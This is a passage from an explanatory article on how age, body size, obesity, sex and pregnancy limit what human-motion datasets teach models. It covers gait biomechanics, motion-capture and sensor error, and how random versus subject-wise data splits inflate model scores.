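# How Age, Body Size, Sex, Pregnancy and Injury Limit What Human-Motion Datasets Can Teach a Model

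## How human movement is recorded and how models of it are tested

A human-motion model is a computer program that takes a recording of a person moving and infers something the recording does not directly contain, such as what the person is doing, whether they have just fallen, how hard a knee is working, or what shape their body is. Engineers build these models by machine learning: they gather recordings along with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs come close to those answers.

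The volunteers in such recordings are often alike in age, health and build, and are typically young and healthy. *Estimating Biomechanical Time-Series with Wearable Sensors* (Gurchiek, Cheney and McGinnis, 2019) reviewed 46 studies that used worn sensors to estimate the motion or loading of joints, limbs and muscles. Of all the participants on whom those studies tested their methods, 64% were unimpaired men, 29% were unimpaired women and 7% had an impairment. Many of the people who might use the models are old, heavy, pregnant, injured or ill, and may move differently. Researchers can measure how much worse a model does on these people, but they need to take care, because the way they divide their data can change a model's score by more than the choice of model does.

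### What the instruments measure

In marker-based motion capture, several cameras track reflective markers on a person's body. Software combines the camera views into the path of each marker through space, then uses these paths to calculate the angle of each joint at each instant. In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026), eight cameras taking 240 images a second recorded 72 people who had undergone surgery to rebuild a knee ligament as they hopped sideways on one leg. Each person wore 56 markers.

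The hoppers landed on force plates, rigid panels that measure the strength and direction of the ground's push on the foot (the ground reaction force) and where that push is centred. Neither instrument measures the load at a joint, so researchers use a calculation called inverse dynamics. They start from the force under the foot and the foot's acceleration, apply Newton's laws to find the net turning force at the ankle (the joint moment), and then work up the leg to the knee and hip. The calculation also needs the mass and dimensions of each body segment, which are usually estimates.

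Force plates are expensive, cover only a few square metres of floor and are missing from clinics and workplaces, as Santos, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*. They and others therefore train models to estimate ground reaction forces from the markers alone.

An inertial sensor (IMU) is a small worn device that can be used almost anywhere. It contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration and also registers gravity, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Many also have a magnetometer, which acts as a compass. Software adds up the rotation to estimate a limb's orientation, but small errors add up too, so it uses the accelerometer and any magnetometer to correct the drift. With enough sensors, inverse dynamics works for a leg swinging freely. Once the foot is on the ground, Gurchiek and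 colleagues point out, the calculation also needs the contact force, which an inertial sensor does not measure. A learned model can estimate that force, but it relies on how motion and force were related in the people it was trained on, so training on a narrow cohort can make its estimates less accurate for other people.

Video records movement without attaching anything to the body. A model estimates joint positions from the images or fits a three-dimensional body surface to the person in them. Video is also used to check other instruments, since a human can watch it and write down what happened.

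Some model outputs are categories, such as the activity label "sitting" or a fall alarm that is on or off. Others, such as joint angles, joint moments and body shapes, are quantities. A model can be slightly wrong about a quantity, so these outputs need a different measure of error.

### One gait cycle

Researchers in this field have studied walking more closely than any other movement. A gait cycle runs from one heel strike to the next heel strike of the same foot. In a cycle that starts with the right foot, the right heel lands and both feet are briefly on the ground until the left toes lift. The right leg then carries the body alone while the left swings forward. When the left heel lands, both feet are down again until the right toes lift, and the right foot swings forward until its heel strikes again. *Determination of Spatiotemporal Gait Parameters Using a Smartphone's IMU in the Pocket*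 divides the cycle at the same four events, the heel strike and toe lift of each foot.

Each foot is on the ground for about 60% of the gait cycle (the stance phase) and in the air for the other 40% (the swing phase), according to *Present and future of gait assessment in clinical practice*. The stance phases of the two feet therefore overlap for about 20% of the cycle, in two periods of double support lasting roughly 10% each.

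In *Normative Database of Spatiotemporal Gait Metrics Across Age Groups*, Mobbs, Fernando and colleagues (2025) measured 313 healthy adults over a 50-metre walk with one inertial sensor on the breastbone. The speed, cadence and step length below are the lowest and highest of their age-group averages. They say the accuracy of their exact method has not been validated, so these numbers are only a guide. The step width comes from *Estimation of Reference Values of Gait Spatiotemporal and Kinematic Parameters* (Jung, Yamashina and colleagues, 2023), which used markerless video to measure 334 healthy older adults in Japan.

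| Parameter | Meaning | Typical adult average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking speed | Distance divided by time | 1.16–1.36 m/s |
| Cadence | Steps per minute | 106–116 |
| Step length | Distance forward from one heel to the other heel | 0.60–0.73 m |
| Step width | Sideways distance between the heels | 0.15–0.17 m |
| Double support | Share of the cycle with both feet down | About 20% |

At 110 steps a minute, a two-step cycle lasts about 1.1 seconds, and each period of double support lasts about a tenth of a second. A sensor that takes 50 readings a second takes five or six during each of these periods.

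### From raw signal to label

Ustad, Logacjov and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an Activity Type Recognition Model Classifying Daily Physical Behavior*, recorded 18 people aged 70 to 95 in and around their homes. They processed the recordings using activity recognition, which labels sensor data as walking, standing, sitting and so on. Each person wore one accelerometer on the thigh and another on the lower back, both sampling 50 times a second (50 Hz). Because an accelerometer registers gravity, the thigh sensor shows whether the thigh is upright, as in standing, or roughly level, as in sitting. The back sensor helps to separate sitting from lying.

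A camera on the chest pointed down at the legs. To align the video with the sensor data, most participants rose on their toes and dropped their heels three times, which leaves an obvious spike in the signal. The researchers then filtered the signals and cut them into five-second windows, each of which a model classifies as one item. A window held 250 samples from each of six signals (two sensors, three axes), or 1,500 numbers. Software reduced these to 161 features, which are summary numbers such as a signal's average or how much it varies.

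A classifier used the features to assign one activity label to each window. It consisted of 1,024 small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. Human raters labelled the video frame by frame, and the activity that filled most of a window counted as its true label. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on the recordings they both labelled.

A participant's average bout of standing lasted about six seconds or less, so many windows must have contained both standing and another activity. The single label on such a window is partly wrong whatever the model does. There is no agreed window length, and Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies had used windows from about half a second to ten seconds. In their benchmark, *HARENA*, which runs 19 kinds of model on 29 activity datasets, switching between two- and three-second windows changed the average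 score by less than two points out of 100 on 26 of the datasets.

### Measures of error

Suppose a test contains 100 windows, 20 of them standing. A model labels 25 windows as standing and is right about 18.

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model detects: 18 of 20, or 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone. Of the 80 other windows it wrongly labelled 7, so 73 of 80, or 0.91.
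- Precision is the share of its detections that are right: 18 of 25, or 0.72.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80. It runs from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 is the average over all activities, with rare ones counting as much as common ones.

Plain accuracy here is 91%, even though more than a quarter of the "standing" labels are wrong. This problem is much worse with rare events. On 10,000 windows containing 10 falls, a fall detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would catch 9 falls and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 0.08.

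The simplest measure of a model's accuracy in estimating quantities is the mean absolute error, the average size of its errors. If a model gives knee angles of 12°, 30° and 55° where motion capture gives 10°, 35° and 53°, the errors are 2°, 5° and 2°, and the mean absolute error is 3°. Studies of forces often report R² instead, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a model worse than that.

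### Who is in the test set

All these scores depend on which data the researchers hold back for testing. In a random split, they shuffle all the windows or trials and set some aside, so the same person usually appears in both the training and the test set. In a subject-wise split, no person appears in both. The most thorough version is the leave-one-subject-out test, in which researchers train the model on everyone but one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. This measures how well the model works on new people who resemble the volunteers, but not on anyone else.

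Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with random splits using an imaginary study of four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the groups, so with a subject-wise split, a model that diagnoses from speed is right about half the time. If each person is instead recorded ten times and the recordings are split at random, the model is trained on nine recordings of the healthy person who walks at 0.4 metres a second and tested on the tenth. It scores 100% because it recognises each person by their speed, without having learned anything about the disease.

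People can be identified by how they walk. Park, Lee and Koo (2021), in *Uniqueness of gait kinematics in a cohort study*, recorded 488 people with motion capture and could tell whether two gait cycles came from the same person with 99.71% accuracy. A wrist accelerometer worn in daily life gives less accurate results, but they are still far better than chance. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, used three minutes of walking data per person. In groups of 100, where a guess would be right 1% of the time, their best model identified the correct person in 78% of cases when they split the seconds at random into training and test sets, and in 28% when the two sets came from different days. Much of what identifies someone therefore seems to be specific to the day, perhaps how the device sat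 on the wrist, and a random split lets a model use that as well.

Splitting recordings at random between training and testing inflates accuracy greatly when each person has only one label, because the model can get the label right by recognising the person. Karbalaie and colleagues trained models to tell from hopping whether a participant feared another injury. Half of the participants did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One type of model reached 91% with a random split but 66% when tested on people left out of training, so well over half of its apparent improvement over guessing came from recognising participants.

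In activity recognition the shortcut is weaker, since everybody walks and sits, but a model still benefits from having seen how a particular person does it. On smartphone recordings of 30 people, Saeb and colleagues got an error of about 2% with a random split and 7 to 9% with a subject-wise split. Across 29 datasets, Burzer and colleagues found that macro-F1 was a median of 15.0 points lower on new people than on unseen stretches from the training participants. The 30-person dataset had the smallest drop, 3.9 points. Datasets with small drops came from laboratories with scripted activities and a fixed sensor position, while one recorded in daily life had a drop of 46.2 points.

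Splitting trials at random also overstates the accuracy of force estimates. When Santos and colleagues ran identical models on two datasets, R² was 0.04 to 0.19 higher with a random split of trials than when test subjects were kept out of training. They also checked forty published force estimators. Twenty-one were demonstrably tested on people excluded from training, seven were not or had a headline result from people already seen in training, and the published text was unclear for the other twelve.

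Some researchers instead split each recording in time, training on the beginning and testing on the end. *IMU-Bench* (2026) notes that, for one of its own datasets, this split measures recognition later in the same recording, not performance on new people. This is a good test for a device that its owner will calibrate, but not for one that must work for new users without calibration.

### The generalisation gap

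Call the people a model learned from the source group, and the people it is meant to work for the target group. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new people from the source group and its error on the target group. Say an activity recogniser trained on young adults has an F1 score of 0.97 under a random split, 0.90 on young adults it has never seen, and 0.80 on people over 70. The gap is 0.10. Anyone who started from 0.97 would report 0.17, and would blame old age for a loss that any stranger would have caused. (The phrase has other uses. Burzer and colleagues apply it to the drop from seen to unseen people within one dataset, which here is the step from 0.97 to 0.90.)

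Even a correctly calculated gap may have little to do with differences between the people recorded. When Santos and colleagues trained force models on data from one laboratory and tested them on data from another, average R² was negative in every case. One laboratory had recorded walking, running and jumping, while the other had recorded workers lifting and moving patients. The laboratories also used different cameras, marker positions and calibration, so the results don't show how much the change of people contributed. Data processing can also reduce R². In one of the two datasets, expressing the forces and body positions in differently rotated coordinates alone cut R² for the forward-and-back force from 0.675 to 0.108.

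Different kinds of study answer different parts of the question. Laboratory comparisons that use the same instruments and task for everyone can establish how much two groups differ in their movement, but not whether the difference makes a model less accurate. Surveys of datasets show which groups a model could have learned from. Statistical theory helps estimate how far a score from ten similar volunteers may be from the true value. To measure the gap in a model's performance, researchers have to run the same model on both groups. Recordings from daily life then show whether the result holds outside the laboratory, where falls are not staged and sensors may be worn crooked. Experiments that change the training data come closest to identifying a cause. If the error on older adults falls when older adults are added to the training set, but not when the same number of young adults are added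 instead, the error was due to the lack of older adults rather than the amount of data.

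## Laboratory comparisons of how people move at different ages

Age can cause a generalisation gap only if people of different ages move differently. Researchers who compare age groups in the laboratory nearly always have them walk across a flat floor.

### Children

Children usually start to walk between 12 and 14 months, according to *Evolution of joint power across the lifespan during walking*. At first they keep their feet wide apart, take small steps and spend much of each gait cycle with both feet on the ground. *Reference Values of Spatial and Temporal Gait Parameters* describes these as useful adaptations in a walker who is still unsteady.

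Young children walk faster as they get older. Rygelová, Uchytil and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of spatiotemporal gait parameters and their variability in typically developing children*, recorded 64 children aged two to six on a 10-metre walkway. Three-year-olds were faster than two-year-olds by 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of spread), and six-year-olds were faster than two-year-olds by 1.77. If speeds follow a bell curve, the average six-year-old walks faster than about 96% of two-year-olds. Some of the difference comes from longer legs, so the researchers also compared the children after scaling for leg length.

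Researchers disagree about when walking becomes adult-like, and the answer depends on what they measure. *Three-dimensional gait analysis of lower extremity gait parameters in Japanese children* cites earlier work that found adult-like patterns, including joint angles, at 7 to 11 years. *Reference Values* reports that the speed and length of steps become adult-like at around 8. But *The three-dimensional kinematics and spatiotemporal parameters of gait* notes that step length, speed and cadence depend on body size, so they keep changing until a child is fully grown. Two groups of children aged 6 to 13 averaged 118 and 122 steps a minute, slightly more than the 106 to 116 that Mobbs and colleagues measured in adults.

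Stride regularity seems to be the last part of gait to mature. *Complexity of modular neuromuscular control increases and variability decreases* reports that toddlers aged about 13 months took 1.05 seconds per stride on average. The standard deviation from one stride to the next was 0.17 seconds in the toddlers, 0.15 in preschoolers aged about three, and 0.02 in adults. *Can developmental trajectories in gait variability provide prognostic clues in motor adaptation* found that variability continues to shrink through childhood and adolescence. *Gait variability development in autistic individuals across childhood and adulthood* also found less variability at older ages in people aged 4 to 35, with a steeper decline in the non-autistic participants. In a model's training data, a ten-year-old's average stride may therefore resemble an adult's even though the child's strides vary more.

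### Older adults at their own pace

Walking speed then holds roughly steady for decades. In the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, it starts to fall only among people in their sixties, according to *Age-related changes in gait biomechanics and their impact on the metabolic cost* (Boyer, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), a review that came out of a US National Institute on Aging workshop.

*Age-Related Differences in Joint Kinematics and Spatiotemporal Parameters* lists the usual findings in older adults: slower walking, shorter strides, more variable steps, longer double support (when both feet are on the ground) and less movement at the ankle. In meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, older adults show about 5° less plantarflexion, the downward pointing of the foot during push-off.

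*Aging in motion* quantifies several of these differences, though at brisk speeds. Young adults walked at 2.01 metres a second and older adults at 1.41. The older adults' strides were 20% shorter, their cadence was 12% lower, and they spent 17.6% of the gait cycle in double support, compared with 12.2% for the young adults. When they did a second task while walking, their speed fell to 1.20 metres a second and double support rose to 20.2%.

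*A full-body motion capture gait dataset of 138 able-bodied adults* (Van Criekinge, Saeys and colleagues, 2023) covers the adult age range more evenly. Its participants, aged 21 to 86, walked barefoot along a 12-metre walkway at their own chosen speed. Earlier full-body reference datasets included nobody over 72, although gait keeps changing after that age. Analyses of the new recordings found that push-off power, joint range and peak muscle activity decline with age. One analysis found that the sideways margin of stability (roughly, how far the moving body is from toppling over the edge of the foot) also declined with age, but another found no effect of age on dynamic balance margins.

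Van Criekinge and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset cannot support an analysis of speed, because everyone in it chose their own walking speed. This is a limitation because walking slowly changes a person's gait at any age.

### Walking at the same speed

Yu, Wang and Zheng (2025) note in *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* that speed affects stride length, cadence and joint angles. When people choose their own speed, older people often walk more slowly than younger people and bend their knees through a smaller range. The slower speed could account for some or all of the difference at the knee. To separate the effect of age from that of speed, researchers have both groups walk at the same speed.

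DeVita and Hortobágyi (2000), in *Age causes a redistribution of joint torques and powers during gait*, compared 12 older adults (average age 69) with 14 young adults (average age 21), all walking at 1.48 metres a second. The older adults' steps were only 4% shorter and their cadence 4% higher. The joint moments that straighten the leg and hold the body up during stance added up to almost the same total in both groups, but the hip contributed 58% more in the older adults, the knee 50% less and the ankle 23% less. Biomechanists call this the distal-to-proximal shift, because joints near the trunk take over work from joints further away.

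Two later studies measured the same shift. In *More push from your push-off* (2018), Browne and Franz had young and older adults walk on a treadmill at their preferred speeds, which were similar (1.30 metres a second for the young and 1.25 for the older adults). *Plantar flexor muscle size, composition and strength* (Gladfelter, Kent and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 adults in their thirties with 12 in their seventies, walking first at 1.25 metres a second and then at 30% above each person's preferred speed.

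| Study | Speed | Ankle, older compared with younger | Hip, older compared with younger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeVita and Hortobágyi | 1.48 m/s | 29% less work | 279% more work |
| Browne and Franz | About 1.3 m/s | 28% less peak power | Larger share of the work |
| Gladfelter and colleagues | 1.25 m/s | 12% less work (could be chance) | 40% more work |
| Gladfelter and colleagues | About 1.85 m/s | 23% less work | 60% more work |

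Both later studies summarise the shift with a redistribution ratio, 2H / (A + H), where H is the positive work done at the hip and A is the positive work done at the ankle. The ratio is 0 if the ankle does all of this work, 1 if the two joints share it equally and 2 if the hip does all of it. In Gladfelter and colleagues' younger group, the ratio was 0.56 at both speeds. In the older group, it was 0.76 at the slower speed and 0.86 at the faster one, so the difference between the groups was larger when the task was harder.

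The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is much less certain. Hortobágyi, Rider and colleagues (2016), in *Age and muscle strength mediate the age-related biomechanical plasticity of gait*, confirmed the direction in 32 young and 32 old adults walking at 1.5 metres a second. The 279% figure comes from 26 people, and the hip does so little work in young adults that a small absolute change is a large percentage. The 40% in the table is a difference of 0.04 joules per kilogram of body mass.

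Some supposed signs of age shrink when older and younger adults walk at matched speeds. Gladfelter and colleagues found that the knee moved through 44° during stance in older adults and 46° in younger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the older adults kept the knee more bent, by about 5° at heel strike and 7° in mid-stance. Boyer and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis, which the workshop report summarises, found that older adults still take shorter strides and have longer double support when they walk as fast as younger adults.

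Matching speeds also has a drawback, because slowing down may be a response to ageing. Cronin (2017), in *Slower walking speed in older men*, used ultrasound to observe the calf muscles. Older men's muscles shortened at a rate better suited to producing force when the men walked at their own preferred speed than when they walked at young men's preferred speed. The men may therefore walk slowly to make up for weaker calves, in which case a comparison at one fixed speed removes part of the effect of age. People using a wearable device walk at their own pace, so a model trained on young adults has to handle slower walking and the shift to the hip at the same time.

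### Why older people walk differently

Weak calf muscles are an obvious possible cause of the shift in work to the hip, since they supply most of the power for push-off. Gladfelter and colleagues found that their older participants' calf muscles were about 25% smaller in cross-section and 27% weaker than those of the younger participants. But among the older adults, neither size nor strength was related to how far work had shifted to the hip. This is weak evidence against calf weakness as the cause, because only a strong relationship would show up in 12 people, and all of them were fairly active. The younger group was also 16 kilograms heavier on average, and strength per kilogram of body mass did not differ between the groups.

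There are other reasons to doubt that strength alone explains how gait changes with age. Boyer and colleagues point to studies that found changes at 50 to 64, before muscle function usually declines much, and note that walking rarely demands anything close to a muscle's maximum. Browne and Franz showed people how hard they were pushing forward against the ground as they walked and asked them to push 20% harder. The older adults, who normally pushed 19% less than the young, increased their push by 14%, enough to close more than half of the gap, so they evidently had some capacity that they weren't using.

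The Achilles tendon may also contribute to age differences in walking. It works as a spring, storing energy as the body moves over the foot and returning it at push-off. Older adults tend to have less stiff Achilles tendons, though Boyer and colleagues describe the evidence that this affects walking as inconsistent. In *Reduced Achilles Tendon Stiffness Disrupts Calf Muscle Neuromechanics in Elderly Gait* (2022), Krupenevich, Beck and colleagues argue that it does. They observe that strength training makes leg muscles stronger but generally fails to increase ankle power.

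Eyesight, balance organs and feeling in the feet and joints also decline with age, and nobody has worked out how much this changes gait. The effect of caution is even harder to isolate. *Interactions Between Different Age-Related Factors Affecting Balance Control in Walking* offers one possible link between balance and weakness. When healthy young adults were given a false sensation of falling, they corrected mainly by rolling the ankle if they were walking at 80 steps a minute, and mainly by changing where they placed the next foot if they were walking at 110. Quicker steps may therefore suit older people because they allow balance corrections that rely less on the ankle.

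Making a young person clumsy does not reproduce the whole pattern. In *Aging in motion*, young adults who put on a suit designed to simulate old age slowed to 1.53 metres a second, most of the way to the older adults' 1.41. But their strides shortened by only 5%, and their cadence dropped below that of the older adults. (Young actors who imitate an old person's walk don't get it right either, as Yu and colleagues found.)

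No experiment can age a volunteer's muscles and leave the nerves young, but a simulation can. Song and Geyer (2018), in *Predictive neuromechanical simulations indicate why walking performance declines with aging*, built a virtual body whose leg muscles respond to simulated reflexes. They then aged its skeleton, muscles and nervous system separately. *Interactions Between Different Age-Related Factors*, which reuses their settings to turn a 20-year-old into an 80-year-old, gives the main ones:

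- muscle strength 30% lower and contraction speed 20% lower
- 10% of leg mass moved to the trunk
- hip range 20% smaller
- nerve signals delayed by 15% more

Together, the changes produced a gait consistent with that of elderly people. When the changes were made separately, only those to muscle made walking worse, according to the Physiological Society, whose journal published the work. Loss of muscle mainly reduced energy efficiency, and the virtual walker's preferred speed fell when it adapted to muscle fatigue. Song and Geyer conclude that restoring muscle may be the only effective way to improve walking in elderly people.

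That seems to conflict with the disappointing results of strength training. But both findings may be true, since the simulated muscles lost contraction speed as well as strength, and strength training need not restore speed. The model also simplifies the body and assumes a particular arrangement of reflexes, so it shows that muscle loss could produce these changes, not that it does so in people. It doesn't establish why older people fall, either. When *Interactions Between Different Age-Related Factors* gave nine young and nine old virtual walkers a false sensation of tilting, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly, and none of the walkers fell in the next four steps.

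### From fit to frail

An average for "older adults" covers people who move very differently. In Browne and Franz's study, preferred walking speed had a standard deviation of 0.20 metres a second in the older group and 0.12 in the young group. If those speeds follow a bell curve, about 40% of the older adults walked faster than the average young adult, and about one in six walked slower than 1.05 metres a second. In Gladfelter and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of hip work was four times as large in the older group as in the younger group at the same speed.

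Even these groups leave out most frail people. Gladfelter and colleagues' older participants did 267 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week, well above the recommended 150, and preferred the same walking speed as people half their age. Boyer and colleagues see this often enough in the literature to suspect that laboratories mostly study a highly mobile minority. About a third of adults over 70 have limitations in walking and balance that interfere with daily life, according to *Mapping the Multidimensional Link Between Spatiotemporal Gait Features and Metabolic Cost*. Van Criekinge and colleagues excluded able-bodied volunteers who reported poor eyesight, had pain when walking or had a disorder that might affect movement. Such rules help separate the effects of age from those of disease, but they would also exclude many people who might wear a fall detector.

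Chung, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparative study of young-old and old-old people* that few studies separate the young-old from the old-old. Data from an active 70-year-old may be a poor substitute for data from a frail 85-year-old when training a model.

### Change within one person and walking outside the laboratory

Nearly all these comparisons are cross-sectional, meaning they record different people at each age, all at about the same time. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old also grew up in different decades, and may differ in height, work history and lifelong exercise. People who died young or can no longer walk to the laboratory are missing from the older group, which probably makes ageing look milder than it is. The Baltimore study follows people for years, but its speed curve is also cross-sectional.

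Following the same people over time can show who declines and when. Boyer and colleagues report that in the Health, Aging and Body Composition Study, the participants whose walking slowed most over four years were those who lost the most thigh muscle while gaining fat between the muscles. Measuring each participant once could have shown that people with more of this fat walk more slowly, but not which change came first or how quickly a given person was slowing.

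The laboratory also removes much of what makes walking difficult. Van Criekinge and colleagues' participants walked barefoot in a straight line on a level floor, with markers and electrodes attached. Each provided, on average, six usable strides for joint angles and two for forces, which is enough to calculate an average stride but very little for estimating how much a person's strides vary. Boyer and colleagues say the main gaps in the research include the measurement of older people's gait in the real world and the effect of surroundings such as uneven ground.

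## Laboratory comparisons by body size, sex and pregnancy

Some studies of ageing have two groups walk at the same speed. This comparison is fair only if the groups' legs are about the same length, because a small child can have to run to keep up with a tall man walking easily. To compare people of different sizes, researchers need a measure of speed that accounts for leg length.

### Speed relative to leg length

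In the simplest model of walking, the body is a mass m on top of a rigid leg of length L. While the foot is on the ground, the leg pivots over it like an upside-down pendulum, so the mass travels along an arc of radius L. Anything moving along an arc at speed v needs a force of mv²/L towards the centre, which here is the foot. A leg can push the body up but can't pull it down, so gravity has to provide this force, and it provides at most mg. Dividing the force needed by the force available gives the Froude number:

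(mv²/L) / (mg) = v²/gL

The Froude number has no units and doesn't depend on mass. William Froude devised it to compare ships of very different sizes, according to *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity*, and the zoologist Alexander later used it to estimate the speed of dinosaurs from their footprints. Above a value of 1, walking becomes impossible because gravity can't hold the body on its arc over the planted leg. People switch to a run well before that, at about 0.5, according to *Gait Transitions in Human Infants*. *Estimation of Quasi-Stiffness of the Human Hip in the Stance Phase* puts their preferred walking speed at about 0.25.

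Suppose a man 1.90 metres tall, with legs 0.93 metres long, walks beside a child whose legs are 0.45 metres long. Both move at 1.5 metres a second.

| Walker | Leg length | v²/gL | Regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tall adult | 0.93 m | 2.25 / (9.81 × 0.93) = 0.25 | Comfortable walk |
| Small child | 0.45 m | 2.25 / (9.81 × 0.45) = 0.51 | On the point of running |

For a comfortable walk, the child would have to slow to about 1.05 metres a second.

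According to the principle of dynamic similarity, two walkers with the same Froude number should move in the same way once their step lengths are divided by leg length and their step times by √(L/g). When the man takes 110 steps a minute, the child at the matching speed should therefore take about 158. A model that has learned the rhythm of adult walking must handle this difference even if the child walks exactly like a small adult. Real children don't quite walk that way. *Constraints on muscle performance provide a novel explanation for the scaling* describes dynamic similarity as a first approximation, and much of *The scaling or ontogeny of human gait kinetics and walk-run transition* is an attempt to explain why people depart from it as they grow.

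### What scaling removes and what it leaves

Researchers usually divide step length by leg length or height, and forces and joint moments by body mass. If one person is 20% heavier than another and pushes on the ground 20% harder, their force per kilogram is the same. This scaling does not remove differences in strength, technique or the distribution of mass around the body.

Dividing by mass can also reverse a result. If someone's mass rises by 20% and their ankle moment by 10%, the moment per kilogram falls by 8%. Browning (2012), in *Locomotion Mechanics in Obese Adults and Children*, recommends using the total moment to estimate the load on a joint, because the joint bears all of it. The moment per kilogram is more useful for testing whether two groups walk differently. A model that estimates moments per kilogram and then multiplies by the user's mass will be wrong for anyone whose moments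 don't rise in proportion to mass.

### Obesity

Studies of obesity mostly group people by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. Browning's review gives typical preferred walking speeds of about 1.2 metres a second for obese adults and 1.4 for other adults, while obese children walk 10 to 15% slower than their peers. At a given speed, obese people keep each foot on the ground longer, spend more time with both feet on the ground and take wider steps. Thicker thighs and the need to keep balance are the likely reasons.

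The evidence that obese people take wider steps is stronger than the evidence for most other differences in their gait. *Comparison of gender, age, and body mass index for spatiotemporal parameters* cites a review of 25 studies of obese children that found moderate evidence for wider steps and a longer stance phase, but no consistent results for other measures of step timing and length. For adults, *Effect of Obesity on Knee and Ankle Biomechanics during Walking* lists studies that found lower speed, lower cadence and longer double support, but for each measure it also lists studies that found no difference. The differences can also be small. In *Obesity May Not Induce Dynamic Stability Disadvantage during Overground Walking*, obese young adults spent 18.9% of the gait cycle in double support, compared with 17.7% for those of normal weight, and there was no clear difference in cadence.

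BMI does not measure where a person carries fat. *The influence of obesity and fat distribution on ankle muscle coactivation* found that obese people who carried fat mainly around the hips and thighs took wider steps and had lower peak vertical forces under the foot than those who carried it mainly around the abdomen.

Browning and Kram (2007), covered by MDedge, had ten obese adults (average BMI 35.5) and ten of normal weight (average BMI 22) walk on a force-measuring treadmill at the same six speeds, from 0.5 to 1.75 metres a second. At 1.5 metres a second, the peak moment straightening the knee was 51% higher in the obese group. Browning attributed the higher forces and knee moments to wider steps. But if the groups were equally tall, the obese group was about 61% heavier, so extra mass alone could account for the 51% difference.

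Other studies in Browning's review support this. The force under the foot rises roughly in proportion to mass. Peak moments at the hip, knee and ankle are usually higher in obese people, but per kilogram the hip and knee moments are similar and the ankle moment is lower. Obese people therefore seem to rely less on the ankle relative to their mass, as older adults do. Findings are less consistent above a BMI of 40. DeVita and colleagues at first found a higher moment only at the ankle, but later work from the same group found higher moments at all three joints.

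Researchers disagree about whether obesity changes joint angles during walking. Some report straighter legs and others don't, but many let people choose their own speed, which itself affects the angles. Measuring the same people before and after weight loss avoids some of this difficulty. Browning describes a study by Hortobágyi and colleagues of people who lost an average of 42 kilograms, about a third of their mass, in the 13 months after surgery. They chose to walk faster afterwards, but the researchers found no change in how far their hips, knees and ankles bent when they walked at a fixed 1.5 metres a second. Extra mass therefore seems to affect forces more than it affects the pattern of movement at a given speed, although some of these people may have kept habits from when they were heavier.

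### Soft tissue and measurement error

Motion capture software uses markers on the skin to locate the bones beneath, but the muscle, fat and skin between marker and bone shift and wobble as the person moves. *Applications and limitations of current markerless motion capture methods* reports errors of 3 to 5 millimetres for markers over bony points on the foot and 5 to 7 millimetres over the soft tissue of the shin and calf. The resulting error in the hip's range of motion may average 4 to 8° in everyday movements. *Effect of the soft tissue artifact on marker measurements* compared markers with moving X-ray images of the bones and found errors of up to about 10° and 18 millimetres. The errors were largest at the thigh and varied greatly from person to person. They are as large as many of the reported differences between groups.

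Obesity increases the wobble and also adds a fixed offset, because the markers start out further from the bone. Standard marker sets include one over each of the two bony points at the front of the pelvis. Browning's group found that in obese people these markers could sit up to 14 centimetres in front of the bone. Software uses them to estimate the centre of the hip joint. Inverse dynamics then multiplies the force by its distance from that centre, so a misplaced centre gives a wrong moment. Browning calculated hip power for the same obese walkers from a standard marker set and from one with extra markers and a digitised pelvis, and the results differed considerably.

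*An alternative technical marker set for the pelvis is more repeatable* notes that the abdomen can also hide the front markers from the cameras. Moving them to the sides of the waist may not help, because fat collects there too. *Effects of an obesity-specific marker set on estimated muscle and joint forces* describes a marker set designed to avoid this problem. Monfrini, Rossetto and colleagues (2023), in *Technological Solutions for Human Movement Analysis in Obese Subjects*, reviewed studies of obese adults published from 2010 to 2022 and found that few reported how reliable their measurements were given soft-tissue error. They recommend using medical imaging to check the less invasive methods.

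Inertial sensors have the same weakness, since a sensor on soft tissue records the tissue's motion as well as the limb's. In *Influence of BMI on Gait Characteristics of Young Adults*, researchers fixed the sensors over bone where they could, but they warn that nobody had validated their system's measurements of twisting movements in overweight people.

Differences in motion-capture accuracy between groups can make a generalisation gap harder to interpret. Suppose a model estimates knee angles from inertial sensors, and its error against motion capture is 4° for lean people and 7° for obese people. The model may be less accurate for obese people, or the motion capture may be, and the errors alone don't show which.

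Difficulty in taking measurements also affects who takes part in studies. *Influence of Sex and Body Size on the Validity of the Microsoft Kinect* reports that participants with a high BMI needed more attempts to get usable recordings with the Kinect, a depth camera. Other researchers turn away people whose bony landmarks they can't find.

### Men and women

Men are taller and heavier than women on average, so comparing the sexes is partly comparing sizes. Height and weight also correlate with sex in activity datasets, which makes it hard to tell which of the three affects a model's output. Women also tend to choose walking speeds close to men's despite having shorter legs, so they walk at a higher Froude number.

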